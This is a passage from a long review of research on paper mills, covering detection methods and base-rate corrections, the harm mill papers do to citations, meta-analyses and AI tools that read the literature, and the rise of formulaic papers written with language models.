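Other evidence makes bad luck or selective checking less convincing as a full explanation. Of the 45 editors, 25 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. The journal lets authors recommend an editor, and editors flagged for retractions handled the papers of 21 authors more often than chance would predict. There may be many more such authors, because the researchers could reliably identify only 8.8% of the journal's authors. Fast acceptance had been very revealing in Hindawi's special issues but was less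 useful here. It picked out 88 editors but few authors who seemed to seek them out, and the journal had once encouraged its editors to be quick.

The researchers then collected PubPeer reports of images that appeared in more than one paper and linked any two papers that shared an image. The resulting network had 2,213 papers and 4,188 links. It formed 20 separate groups, the largest containing 622 papers. Because an image cannot show the results of two different experiments, at least some of the work in these papers did not happen as described. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers.

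Within the larger groups, the researchers used an algorithm to find clusters of papers with especially dense links. Nearly all the clusters were much more concentrated by year and publisher than expected by chance. A mill would produce this pattern if it made papers in batches from a fixed bank of images and placed each batch through a cooperative editor or broker. It could also do so without inside help, by returning to journals that had accepted its work. Searches for duplicates may also exaggerate the concentration, since someone who finds one bad paper is likely to look next at others from the same journal.

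The evidence about brokers is more direct. Richardson and colleagues found that the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA) expanded its list of journals with guaranteed publication from 14 in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and that 188 journals appeared on it at some point. Scopus indexed 106 of them, and 17 were suspected hijacked journals.

Scopus later removed 13 of the 39 indexed journals that the broker ARDA listed in 2020, or 33.3%, compared with 0.5% of all the journals Scopus covered that year. In May 2021, ARDA dropped a group of journals that Scopus had removed, then replaced them with new ones. Removal from Scopus hurt the journals, and perhaps customers whose papers no longer counted, but ARDA kept growing.

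ARDA's list is an advertisement, so it does not prove that the firm had an arrangement with every journal on it. Still, something was clearly wrong with many of these journals. An HIV/AIDS care journal published an article on roasting hazelnuts, and a special education journal published one on detecting malware. In each of the five journals the researchers examined in full, between 34.0% and 98.7% of the articles were outside the journal's stated subject.

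### Which fields are worst affected and how fast the numbers grow

A single percentage for all of science hides large differences, even between neighboring fields. The researchers compared several areas of RNA biology that had recently become popular, using papers from 2002 to 2022. These are the approximate retraction rates, given as the highest for any year except for CRISPR-Cas9, a gene-editing method whose rate stayed low:

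| Subject of papers | Retraction rate |
|---|---|
| CRISPR-Cas9 | 0.1% |
| Transfer RNA and cancer | 1% |
| Circular RNA | 2.5% |
| MicroRNA and cancer | 4% |
| Long non-coding RNA | 4% |

One possible explanation is that people check some fields more carefully than others. To test this, Richardson and colleagues also counted errata, or published corrections. The rate was between 1.5% and 2.5% in every field, which suggests that readers and authors were revisiting papers about equally often. This control is useful but incomplete, because authors often report their own errors, whereas the people who hunt for mills knew that microRNA papers were a good place to look. Even so, attention would have to be extremely uneven to produce a fortyfold difference. A more likely cause is that single-gene studies are easy to write from a template.

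Retraction rates also depend on whether a journal acts on suspect papers. Some journals had retracted more than 10% of their papers on long non-coding RNA, or on microRNA and cancer, while others had retracted almost none. A rate near zero could mean that a journal kept mills out or that it never investigated.

The most widely quoted result is about growth. The researchers combined several expert lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected mill papers and compared its growth with that of other kinds of paper. The yearly percentages below follow from their doubling times:

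| Kind of paper | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 59% |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 23% |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 21% |
| All papers | 15 years | 5% |

If these rates continued for ten years, there would be about 100 times as many suspected mill papers a year, but only 1.6 times as many papers overall. Mill papers could not keep growing that fast for long. The figures also cover only mill papers that someone has found, and the researchers warn that changes in detection effort could produce a false trend. They say that fraud on this scale may always have existed and that people may have only recently started to detect it.

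That extreme possibility seems unlikely, because the counts go by year of publication, and a detector that worked equally well on every year's papers would find the old fraud along with the new. But part of the collection comes from searches for tortured phrases, which mostly catch papers from the few years when text spinners were popular. Mill papers from before or after that period are easier to miss, so the growth up to about 2021 is probably real but less steep than a doubling every 18 months.

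The response has been much smaller than the known problem. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers that the researchers could trace, and they project that the share will never rise much above a quarter. Web of Science and Scopus each remove around a hundred journals a year, about a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers. The researchers could not always tell a commercial mill from a group of academics doing one another favors, so some of these papers may not come from commercial mills.

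### A quarter of a million flagged cancer papers

In January 2026, Baptiste Scancar, Jennifer Byrne and two colleagues published *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, the largest screen of a single field. They trained a program to recognize papers that read like mill products, using only titles and abstracts because full texts are often behind paywalls.

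The researchers trained the program on 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch had labeled as mill products, and on 2,202 controls that they presumed to be genuine. About a third of the controls came from Sweden, Finland and Norway, and another third from four prestigious biology journals. Most of the rest were highly cited papers from Taiwan, and 101 were papers that authors in China had published in the same four journals. The researchers fine-tuned BERT, a language model well suited to sorting text into categories. It scored each sentence separately and flagged papers based on their average score.

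A detector's sensitivity is the share of mill papers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of genuine papers that it does not flag. On 551 papers held back from training, the program had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 96%, and classified 91% of the papers correctly. The researchers also tested it on 3,094 suspected mill papers that image investigators had listed and 3,100 new controls. Sensitivity was again 87%, and specificity was 99%.

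The program then screened 2,647,471 cancer papers published between 1999 and 2024 and flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87%. The yearly share rose from about 1% in the early 2000s to more than 15% in the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, it passed 10% in 2022. The program flagged 22% of papers on stomach cancer but under 2% of those on epidemiology, where a mill would have to invent data for a whole population rather than a few blots.

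The number of flagged papers peaked in 2022 and then fell slightly. The researchers suggest that publishers may have begun to stop mills, that PubMed, the database they used, may not yet have listed all the recent papers, or that mills may have switched to new templates once they had ChatGPT. The last explanation would mean that the detector was becoming obsolete.

The main weakness is in the controls. A paper from *Cell* or a Finnish university differs from a mill paper in many ways besides honesty, including topic, ambition and quality of English. An ordinary, honest study of one gene in liver cancer from a provincial Chinese hospital is much harder to tell apart from a mill paper, and the tests included few if any such studies. The program's specificity may therefore be lower for the papers where it matters most. The program flagged 36% of cancer papers from China and 2% of those from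 the United States, and it is impossible to know how much of this gap comes from mills and how much from writing style or choice of subject.

The researchers acknowledge the risk but say the program did not seem to flag Chinese authors indiscriminately, since authors in China accounted for 90% of the mill papers it missed, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. This argument is weaker than it looks, because half the papers in the tests were controls, and very few of those came from China. Authors in China must therefore have written roughly nine in ten of the mill papers, so they would account for about 90% of the misses even if nationality made no difference.

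A more independent check used 873 cancer papers in which earlier studies had found wrong gene sequences or cell lines. The program flagged 72% of them, although it had no information about those errors. This suggests that it detects something real, but many of the papers were also about the gene topics that mills favor, so the subject alone might account for part of the result. The low rate in the early 2000s is better evidence, because a program that often misclassified honest cancer research as mill work should have flagged more than 1% of the papers from a time when there were few mills or none. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because the topics of cancer research and the people publishing it changed a great deal over the next 20 years.

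The labels on the mill papers are also uncertain. Retraction Watch assigns them by interpreting retraction notices, and more of the labeled papers come from Hindawi's journals than from any other publisher's. Hindawi does not say in its notices whether a particular paper came from a mill, so the program may partly have learned to recognize Hindawi special issues.

For these reasons, the researchers describe a flag as a statistical signal, not an accusation. In early 2026, three journals were using the program to screen submissions, with people making the final decisions. The journals do not tell authors about a flag, because mills could use that information to change their templates.

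### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a detector that works exactly as well as its tests suggest can produce more false alarms than correct ones. This depends on the base rate, which is the share of papers that really come from mills. Consider an imaginary detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, applied to 100,000 papers. All the numbers here are illustrative:

| | If 3% are mill papers | If 15% are mill papers |
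|---|---|---|
| Mill papers | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Correct flags | 2,700 | 13,500 |
| False flags | 4,850 | 4,250 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 36% | 76% |

In the first case, almost two thirds of the flagged papers are genuine. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but when mill papers are rare, the 5% of genuine papers it wrongly flags outnumber all the mill papers. An editor at a typical journal should therefore treat a flag as a reason to look further, while an editor at a journal where mill papers are common can give it much more weight.

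A second detector would help a lot if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same accuracy and the journal acted only when both detectors flagged a paper, then with 3% mill papers there would be 2,430 correct flags and only about 243 false ones. STM says the Integrity Hub combines 20 tools, and this is a good reason to do so. In practice the mistakes are often related, since one clumsy translation could set off several text detectors at once.

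The base rate also explains why the share of papers a detector flags is a poor estimate of the share that come from mills. In the first case above, the detector would flag 7.55% of the papers although only 3% came from mills. *Fake publications in biomedical science* (2025) is one of the few studies to correct for this. The psychologist Bernhard Sabel and colleagues gave a paper one point for each of four features: a private email address, a hospital affiliation, a country with many mill retractions, and an institution with few publications. They subtracted points for features such as a very productive institution, and flagged any paper with more than two points.

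The rule caught 94% of 400 known fakes and wrongly flagged 11.5% of 400 controls. Applied to 1,000 biomedical papers from 2023, it flagged 16.3%. If *p* is the true share of fakes, that 16.3% must consist of 94% of the fakes plus 11.5% of everything else:

0.163 = 0.94*p* + 0.115(1 − *p*)

This gives a *p* of about 0.058, or 5.8%. Only about one flag in three was correct. An earlier version of this work had led others to cite a figure of up to 28% potential fakes, which shows how much the correction can matter.

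A Chinese mill offered Sabel, who edits a journal, $1,000 per paper multiplied by the journal's impact factor. Sabel played along and asked for samples, and the mill sent a list of 98 papers that it had placed. The rule flagged 96 of them. This high detection rate comes from a single mill, and the test did not measure false positives.

The main difficulty is false positives. The controls dated from 2000 and 2010, when mills were rarer but fewer papers came from hospitals in China and India. An honest doctor at a small Indian hospital who uses Gmail would get all four points. If the false-positive rate in 2023 was actually 14% instead of 11.5%, the estimate would fall from 5.8% to 2.9%. The study's figure of $1 billion a year in mill revenue is even less reliable, because it multiplies the estimated number of fakes by an assumed price of $10,000 each.

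For cancer, 9.87% of papers were flagged. The same correction gives an estimate of about 7% from mills with the lower specificity of 96%, and about 10% with 99%. But if the program wrongly flagged one in ten ordinary cancer papers, false positives alone could account for every flag. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10% of cancer papers came from mills, about 30% of the flags would be wrong.

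### Where the estimates agree and where they clash

All these estimates put the number of mill papers far above the number that journals have retracted for coming from a mill, which was only about 0.01% of the papers published in 2019. In all of them, mill papers are concentrated in certain journals and in fields such as molecular cancer research, and their number rose steeply until about 2022. The estimates agree partly because they all depend on papers that investigators had already identified. Papermill Alarm and the cancer program were trained on such papers, and Richardson and colleagues counted papers from similar lists. All the estimates would therefore miss papers from any kind of mill that nobody has caught.

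The estimates conflict most clearly for biology and medicine, where Papermill Alarm gives 3% and Sabel's group 5.8%. The difference may not mean much, because neither method's false positive rate is known and a modest change in either would remove it. The estimate of 7% to 10% for cancer research is compatible with both, because that field is one of the worst affected. For the most recent years, the doubling time of 1.5 years implies that mill papers kept multiplying after 2022, whereas the cancer program shows a slight decline. Neither is reliable for that period, because investigators take years to find new mill papers and language models may have changed how mills write.

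For science as a whole, *Estimating scientific coherence using population-level indicators and research production data* (2026) cites a range of 1.5% to 5% for the share of papers that come from mills. About 5.7 million papers were published in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026), so that would be 85,000 to 285,000 mill papers that year. The lower half of the range seems more likely, because the higher estimates come from biomedicine, which mills are known to favor.

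None of these estimates comes from thoroughly investigating a random sample of papers. That would be slow, but asking for data might separate mill papers from genuine ones better than any text detector. Sabel's group sent authors a questionnaire about 44 neurology papers that an experienced editor found suspicious and 48 that seemed fine. It asked, among other things, whether they would provide their original data. Authors replied for only one of the suspicious papers, compared with 46 of the others.

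## What mill papers did to the research that relied on them

A mill paper that nobody uses gives its buyer an undeserved line on a CV but does little direct harm to science. A mill paper does more harm if other researchers cite it, if someone combines its results with those of genuine studies, or if an AI system repeats its claims. Researchers have studied all three problems, but mostly for retracted papers in general, because many retraction notices do not say whether a mill produced the paper.

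### Citations

In 2022 Retraction Watch exposed the Pharmakon Neuroscience Research Network, a scheme for selling authorship that posed as a group of scientists. In *Beyond Retractions*, McIntosh, Sinclair and Linacre (2026) identified 120 papers in 56 journals that named the network as an affiliation, as a funder or in the acknowledgments. Other publications had cited these papers 7,042 times. The median paper had 41 citations, and only five had none.

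The citations don't necessarily mean the papers did harm. The network advertised for review articles, which summarize earlier research and tend to attract many citations. A paper can also be accurate even if some of its authors paid to be on it. Some of the citations may come from other mill papers, since mills also sell citations.

*Tracing high-profile attention to questionable research* (McIntosh, 2026) followed nearly 2,000 papers connected with the network. Policy documents cited 57 of them, clinical guidelines cited 12, and patents cited 480. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports that all of these papers list the network as an affiliation. But the earlier search found the network's name in only 140 documents, so the larger set probably includes other work by the same authors. A patent may cite a paper only as background.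 The citations in guidelines are more worrying because doctors act on guidelines, but they involve fewer than 1% of the papers.

Most retracted papers attract much less attention. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, drew a random sample of retracted papers and found 397 of them in OpenAlex, a citation database. Just over half had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The median was a single citation, and one paper received 637 of the 2,210. Gracia could confirm how the citing authors used the retracted paper in 24 cases. None of them mentioned the retraction and 15 relied on the results, but 24 cases are too few to give a reliable rate.

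### Systematic reviews and meta-analyses

A systematic review gathers the available studies on a question, and a meta-analysis combines their numerical results into one estimate, usually giving more weight to more precise studies. Guidelines often rely on such reviews, so a paper's inclusion in a meta-analysis can matter more than dozens of passing citations.

In the largest study of this route, *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025), Xu, Fan and colleagues started with 1,330 retracted clinical trials, found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled the results of at least one, and reproduced 3,902 of the meta-analyses. They then recalculated each result without the retracted trials.

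| What changed without the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

One of these meta-analyses compared two fertility drugs, letrozole and clomiphene, by how many dominant follicles (those likely to release an egg) women developed. Across all four trials, women on letrozole had 0.40 fewer follicles on average, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.68 fewer to 0.89 more, so the trials could not show which drug produced more. Without the retracted trial, women on letrozole had 0.20 more on average, with an interval from 0.17 to 0.23 more.

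Xu and colleagues give only the pooled figures, but these imply roughly what the retracted trial reported. When trials disagree strongly, common methods of pooling count them almost equally. If each of the other three trials found about 0.20 more follicles, the fourth must have found about 2.2 fewer:

(0.20 + 0.20 + 0.20 − 2.20) / 4 = −0.40

The fourth trial therefore reversed the average. It also made the result look very uncertain, because the method treated its disagreement with the other trials as real variation. Xu and colleagues do not say why the journal retracted the trial, so it may not have been fabricated, but a fabricated trial with the same numbers would have had the same effect.

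A 2019 guideline on unexplained infertility cited this review and advised against offering letrozole and drugs of its class on their own, on the grounds that they had no benefit over clomiphene. The advice may still be right, since an extra fifth of a follicle may not lead to more pregnancies.

In all, Xu and colleagues found 68 reviews with substantially changed results, and 157 guidelines and similar documents that cited them. But a guideline can cite a review without using the affected result. For example, one review had found more nausea with the drug droperidol than with granisetron, based on 19 trials. Journals later retracted 16 of them, and the difference disappeared in the remaining three. The guideline that cited the review had not used that comparison.

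It is also unclear how much of the change in the table comes from false data. Removing even a sound trial from a small meta-analysis can change the result, and Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison. They did compare reasons for retraction, and found that the direction of the effect changed in 8.5% of meta-analyses when the retracted trials had data problems and in 8.0% when they did not. If bad data caused most of the changes, the gap should be larger. The study does show that many conclusions depend on trials that readers should no longer trust.

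Xu and colleagues found 312 of 1,330 retracted trials in at least one meta-analysis. They estimate that each of those 312 contaminated up to 13 meta-analyses on average.

Only 172 of the 1,330 trials came from paper mills, as far as the retraction records show. In *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, Tang and Cai (2025) focused on mill papers. They compared the references of 200,000 systematic reviews in the life sciences with 10,409 retracted papers that Retraction Watch had labeled as mill products, then read the matching reviews to separate passing mentions from use as evidence. Of the 200,000 reviews, 299 (0.15%) had used at least one of the mill papers as evidence. Most of these had used only one, but one review had used 13.

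These reviews used mill papers as evidence 385 times in total, so they used at most 4% of the mill papers. This may be partly because medical reviews often pool clinical trials, while many known mill papers describe laboratory work on a single gene or, like the table tennis paper in Hindawi's special issue, have little to do with any medical question. The count includes only papers that journals had already retracted, so the true share of affected reviews is probably several times higher, but even then it would be below 1%. Tang and Cai did not measure whether the mill papers changed any conclusions. A 2023 US federal rule cited one affected review when it added uterine cancer to the health conditions linked to the World Trade Center attacks, but this does not mean that the rule depended on a mill paper.

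An older study by Fanelli and colleagues also suggests limited harm. According to Avenell, Bolland and colleagues, it found that retractions had little influence on 50 meta-analyses, though Fanelli's group expected the effect to vary with context.

The harm a mill paper does depends partly on how much other evidence exists. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the odds that the effect changed direction were 2.6 times as high for a meta-analysis of 10 studies as for one of 20 or more. Mill papers are therefore most dangerous on questions that few people have studied, such as the pairings of gene and cancer that many mills chose.

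### AI systems that read the literature

Mill papers can reach a language model through its training data or through a search it runs while answering a question. Gracia searched peS2o, a public collection of scientific texts for training language models, for 38,422 retracted papers and found about 12,200 of them. For 79% of a checked sample, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. The retraction notices for 22% of the matches, roughly 2,700 papers, cited a paper mill or manipulated peer review. The search covered only papers retracted before December 2022, so it missed nearly all of Hindawi's batch retractions.

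Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool used in the study, and an AI model did most of the reading. A paper's presence in training data also doesn't prove that a model will repeat it. In a related test on errors in European Union law, Gracia expected a model trained on the uncorrected texts to favor the errors more than the model it was built from did, but it didn't.

Models have trouble recognizing retracted papers from memory. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to judge the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error.

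Unlike that test, *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) asked about retractions directly. It tested three models, without web search, on 161 highly publicized papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The best model identified 29 of them (18%) as retracted. The models wrongly called only about 0.1% of unretracted papers retracted. Many of their answers said only that the title and abstract contained no sign of a retraction.

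Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which false alarms were far more common. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with more retractions than anyone else, and by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of Joachim Boldt's retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of his unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of the other authors' work. This suggests that the chatbots were partly guessing from the author's reputation, which would not help with a mill paper by an unknown doctor.

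AI tools that search for sources have also missed retractions. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free tools between June and September 2025 on 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited retracted papers. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the paper, and asked whether a journal had retracted it and why. The best tool, ChatGPT 5, answered all five questions correctly for eight papers. The three tools designed for research did not do so for any paper. When asked only about the topic, the tools presented between two and eight of the 15 papers without a warning.

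MIT Technology Review ran a similar test in June 2025 with questions based on 21 retracted papers, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The research tool Elicit used five of the papers in its answers, Perplexity used 11, Ai2 ScholarQA used 17 and Consensus used 18, all without mentioning the retractions. Consensus has since added retraction data to its search. Results also vary with the paper and how the tool works. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay asked about one well-publicized retracted paper, and several tools, including Ai2 ScholarQA, flagged the retraction.

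These tests used tools from 2025 or models without web access, so they probably understate what current systems can do. A tool that looks up every source in a retraction database could avoid most of these errors. Gracia's work on European Union law suggests that models would use the information, since the four larger models he tested chose the corrected version at least 99% of the time once it was labeled. But a lookup can identify only retracted papers, and journals have not retracted most suspected mill papers.

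A hoax shows that a few documents may be enough to mislead a model when there is no other literature. In early 2024, a team led by the medical researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström invented a skin condition called bixonimania. The team published two blog posts about it and put two fake studies on a preprint server, which hosts papers before peer review, according to Smithsonian magazine. Within weeks, Gemini and ChatGPT were describing the condition as real, and peer-reviewed papers later cited the fake studies, according to Futurism. A mill paper on an obscure gene in a rare cancer could have a similar effect, because a model may find few other sources.

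*Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that AI systems that do research will magnify the existing bias toward positive results. A search finds supporting papers more easily than failed experiments, a model summarizes those papers too confidently, and an AI reviewer favors the confident version. Chauhan assigns these stages factors of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, which together multiply the bias by about 2.18. The factors are rough assumptions based on research in neighboring areas, so the total means little, but an increase in bias is plausible. Mill papers would add to the bias if they mostly report positive results.

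### The delay before correction

Before a journal retracts a mill paper, someone has to notice the problem and report it, and the journal has to investigate. Xu and colleagues found a median of 21.3 months between the publication of a trial and its retraction, and a quarter of the trials took about seven and a half years or more. These figures cover only trials that journals retracted, so they understate the delay for bad trials as a whole. More than three years after the Pharmakon network was exposed, journals had retracted only three of its papers.

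Other researchers use mill papers before journals retract them. In Tang and Cai's study, 68% of the uses of mill papers as evidence came before the retraction. The research center CRESS reports that of 50 reviews in leading medical journals that had included retracted studies of any kind, 74% appeared before the retraction. Checking for retractions would have helped only the researchers who used papers that journals had already retracted.

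Retraction does not repair the later work either. Someone has to tell each review's authors, who then have to recalculate their results, and guideline writers have to reconsider any guideline based on the review. Xu and colleagues found that most of the affected reviews had not been corrected. A training collection such as peS2o has the same problem, because a copy made before a retraction stays unchanged unless someone updates it.

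The backlog of unretracted mill papers is probably growing. Journals now retract about two papers per 1,000 each year, according to Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology quoted in Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026). The lowest estimates are that mills produce 1.5% of new papers, or 15 per 1,000. At that rate, journals would retract fewer than one mill paper for every seven published, even if every retraction were of a mill paper.

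The people named on the papers also benefit from the delay. McIntosh traced 278 of the Pharmakon network's authors and found that more than 90% kept publishing after it was exposed in 2022 and 23% were linked to a grant. Some of them may not have known what the network was, but a funder that looked only at their publications and citations would have had no reason to ask about the network.

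## 2023 to 2026: fake and formulaic papers written with language models

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people who wanted to disguise copied text could use a language model to rewrite it in fluent English for almost no money. The rewritten text could evade the text-matching software that journals use, without the garbled wording that had exposed earlier copies.

Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, tested how easily language models can produce redundant papers. They chose three health topics that each already had five or six nearly identical published papers, and had language models reword existing papers. They then changed the stated study population and altered the numbers to match, so the results were invented. Each manuscript took about two hours. The text-matching program iThenticate found an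 overall overlap of 14% to 26% with existing documents, but no more than 5% with any single source, which is too little to trigger an automatic warning. The manuscripts also contained no tortured phrases.

Three manuscripts can show that this is possible but not how often it works. The researchers did not submit them to any journal, and they doubt they would have satisfied a responsible editor without more work. But a producer whose manuscript fails the software check can have the model reword it until it passes.

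Honest researchers also use language models to write. A doctor who has done a real study but writes poor English can have a model correct the grammar, which makes the paper easier to read. Fluent machine-written prose is therefore poor evidence of fraud, and a journal that rejected papers for it would mostly punish people writing in a second language. Inventing results, selling authorship and disguising copied work are dishonest whether or not a model is used.

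### Hundreds of papers from one health survey

When language models can produce the text with little effort, the riskiest part of a fake paper is the data. Public datasets remove that risk. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* makes this point about large American health databases, which anyone can download and which give a paper instant credibility.

The best-studied example is the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), in which the US government interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years. The latest survey has more than 700 variables, from blood chemistry to sleep. Free software packages download the data and prepare it for analysis.

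For *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched two databases for papers with "NHANES" in the title, together with a word such as "association" and either "cross-sectional" or "population". They kept the 341 papers that linked a single factor to a single health condition, published between January 2014 and October 9, 2024.

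| Year | Papers found |
|---|---|
| 2014 to 2021 | about 4 a year |
| 2022 | 33 |
| 2023 | 82 |
| 2024, to October 9 | 190 |

The papers follow a template. The author picks one factor, such as vitamin D or an index of inflammation, and one condition, such as depression, and reports an association between them. Most papers adjust for things like age, sex and smoking but ignore the many other known causes of the condition. To make the next paper, the author changes the factor or the condition. One research group submitted two papers on the same measure of body shape to two journals at the same time, and both journals accepted. One paper was about calcium deposits in the aorta and the other about cognitive impairment.

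Language models cannot be the whole explanation. The count had already risen to 33 in 2022, and nearly all of those papers must predate ChatGPT. The software packages and the demand for publications already existed, and language models probably made a growing practice much faster.

It is also unclear how many of the papers came from mills. The main author worked in China for 2 of the 25 papers from 2014 to 2020 and for 292 of the 316 from 2021 to 2024. Such an abrupt change is better explained by a few organized producers than by a worldwide trend, but a method can also spread quickly among honest researchers who face the same promotion rules. Suchak and colleagues say they do not attribute individual papers to mills.

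### How real data produce false findings

Suppose a group tests 100 pairs of variables from NHANES, and none of the pairs is related in the population. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 5% of the time. On average, five of the 100 results will be significant. The group writes five papers and never mentions the other 95 tests. If it also tests each pair separately in young, middle-aged and old people, it can expect about 14 pairs to be significant in at least one age group.

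Nobody fabricated anything in this example. An editor who asked for the data would get a genuine government dataset, and a reviewer who reran the analysis would get the same p-value. Carlisle used spreadsheets to catch people who had copied and pasted numbers, but that would not work here. The error is in the tests the group left out, which a reader of one paper cannot see.

To estimate how much this matters, Suchak and colleagues took the 28 papers on depression, each of which reported a significant association with a different factor or a similar one, and treated them as one study with 28 tests. They applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which aims to limit the expected share of false findings among those accepted, here to 5%. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. Each one is then multiplied by the number of tests, divided by its rank, and multiplied by a further factor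 that allows for related variables, about 3.93 for 28 tests. The paper on inflammatory bowel disease ranked 13th, with a p-value of 0.002:

0.002 × 28 / 13 × 3.93 ≈ 0.017

That is still below 0.05, so the finding remained significant. The next smallest p-value, 0.008 for muscle mass, rose to 0.059, so that finding did not. Of the 28 findings, 13 remained significant. The 15 that did not were all from 2023 or 2024. The findings of all four earlier papers remained significant, but four is a very small number for comparison.

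A finding that is no longer significant after the correction may still be true, and statisticians can reasonably disagree about how many tests to count. But 28 is probably too few, because it includes only published tests. In the invented example, a correction based on the five published papers would ignore the 95 tests that found nothing.

The choice of survey years is also suspicious. Fourteen of the papers examined the same index of inflammation, but only four of those used all the years for which NHANES had the necessary data. Two of the fourteen looked for a link between the index and diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020. There can be good reasons for leaving out years, but an author who gives none may have tried several ranges and kept the one that gave the desired result.

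Correcting for multiple tests does not help when a third factor explains a real association. Maupin and colleagues found three papers reporting that people with low vitamin D were more likely to be depressed. A more careful study, also based on NHANES, found that the link disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and reliable access to food. People who eat badly may have both low vitamin D and depression, and vitamin D may not help their depression. The three simple papers had about 30 citations in total, compared with two for the more careful study.

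### The same study up to six times

Maupin and colleagues also searched 3,465 NHANES papers published from January 2021 to July 2025 for papers that repeated one another. They found 411 that tested the same factor against the same condition in the same national population as another paper, covering 156 pairs of factor and condition. Journals published six papers in one year on whether a diet and lifestyle score is related to chronic kidney disease.

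These figures are slightly too high because they include the first paper on each pair, which repeated nothing. Without those first papers, 255 remain. Even so, the number of duplicated papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. If authors had chosen topics independently from the same range each year, duplicates should have risen at most about fourfold, because doubling the number of papers roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could match.

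The researchers see paper mills as the only plausible explanation for the surge as a whole, since a mill could sell one study several times to different customers. Their evidence does not support so strong a claim. They concede in the same article that they cannot tell a mill from a researcher who has used AI to enter an unfamiliar field and does not know its literature. A fashionable new health index could attract many such researchers at once. Simultaneous submissions look more like the work of a mill, but they could also come from strangers who had the same easy idea.

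Journals could have caught many of the duplicates without special software. In 67 cases, a journal published a duplicate of a paper it had already published, and 29 of these were at *Frontiers in Nutrition*. An editor could have found the earlier paper by searching the journal's website for the two terms in the title.

### Nine datasets with far more papers than expected

Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, examined whether the same thing was happening elsewhere. They counted the papers that mentioned each of 36 health and biomedical datasets and used the counts for 2014 to 2022 to forecast the following years. In 2025, the counts for nine datasets exceeded their forecasts by more than the margin of error.

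| Dataset | Papers in 2025 as a multiple of 2022 | Access to the data |
|---|---|---|
| CDC WONDER (US health statistics) | 17.4 | Open |
| TriNetX (patient records) | 8.0 | Licensed institutions |
| FAERS (reports of drug side effects) | 5.6 | Open |
| FinnGen (Finnish genetic data) | 5.5 | By application, but some results are open |
| Global Burden of Disease | 3.2 | Open |
| CHARLS (older people in China) | 2.9 | By application |
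| NHANES | 2.4 | Open |
| UK Biobank | 2.3 | By application, but some results are open |
| MIMIC (intensive care records) | 2.3 | Approved users |

Together, the nine had 23,005 papers in 2025, about 11,577 more than forecast. Papers mentioning "genomics", which the researchers used as a control, increased by a factor of 1.4. Titles also became more alike. The word "trends" appeared in 20% of CDC WONDER titles in 2022 and 69% in 2025.

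The 11,577 extra papers are not all mill papers, or even all bad, because honest epidemiologists who now write code in an afternoon instead of a month also add to the excess. The evidence from titles is weak for some datasets, since no word in UK Biobank titles gained more than about four percentage points. Growth was fastest in China, where output rose 4.2-fold, but output also nearly doubled in the rest of the world. Nearly half of the American increase involved TriNetX, which is available only through institutions that pay for a license.

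Application forms have evidently not been enough to stop the growth shown in the table. Suchak and colleagues recommended a popular remedy, in which data providers issue each project an access key or application number, as UK Biobank does, and require authors to quote it. Five of the nine datasets, including UK Biobank, already had some restriction on access, although authors may have used the openly available results for two of them. Open access does not guarantee growth, since the number of papers using The Cancer Genome Atlas, which is easy to download from, fell by a fifth.

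Some producers may not need to run an analysis. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* questions whether papers that republish extracts from the Global Burden of Disease study's long supplementary files count as original work.

### Invented references

Language models made some fake papers harder to recognize, but they also introduced a new marker, invented references. A model asked for sources may supply a plausible title, real researchers' names and a believable date for a paper that does not exist. Earlier studies estimated that 30% to 69% of the references models produced on biomedical subjects were invented.

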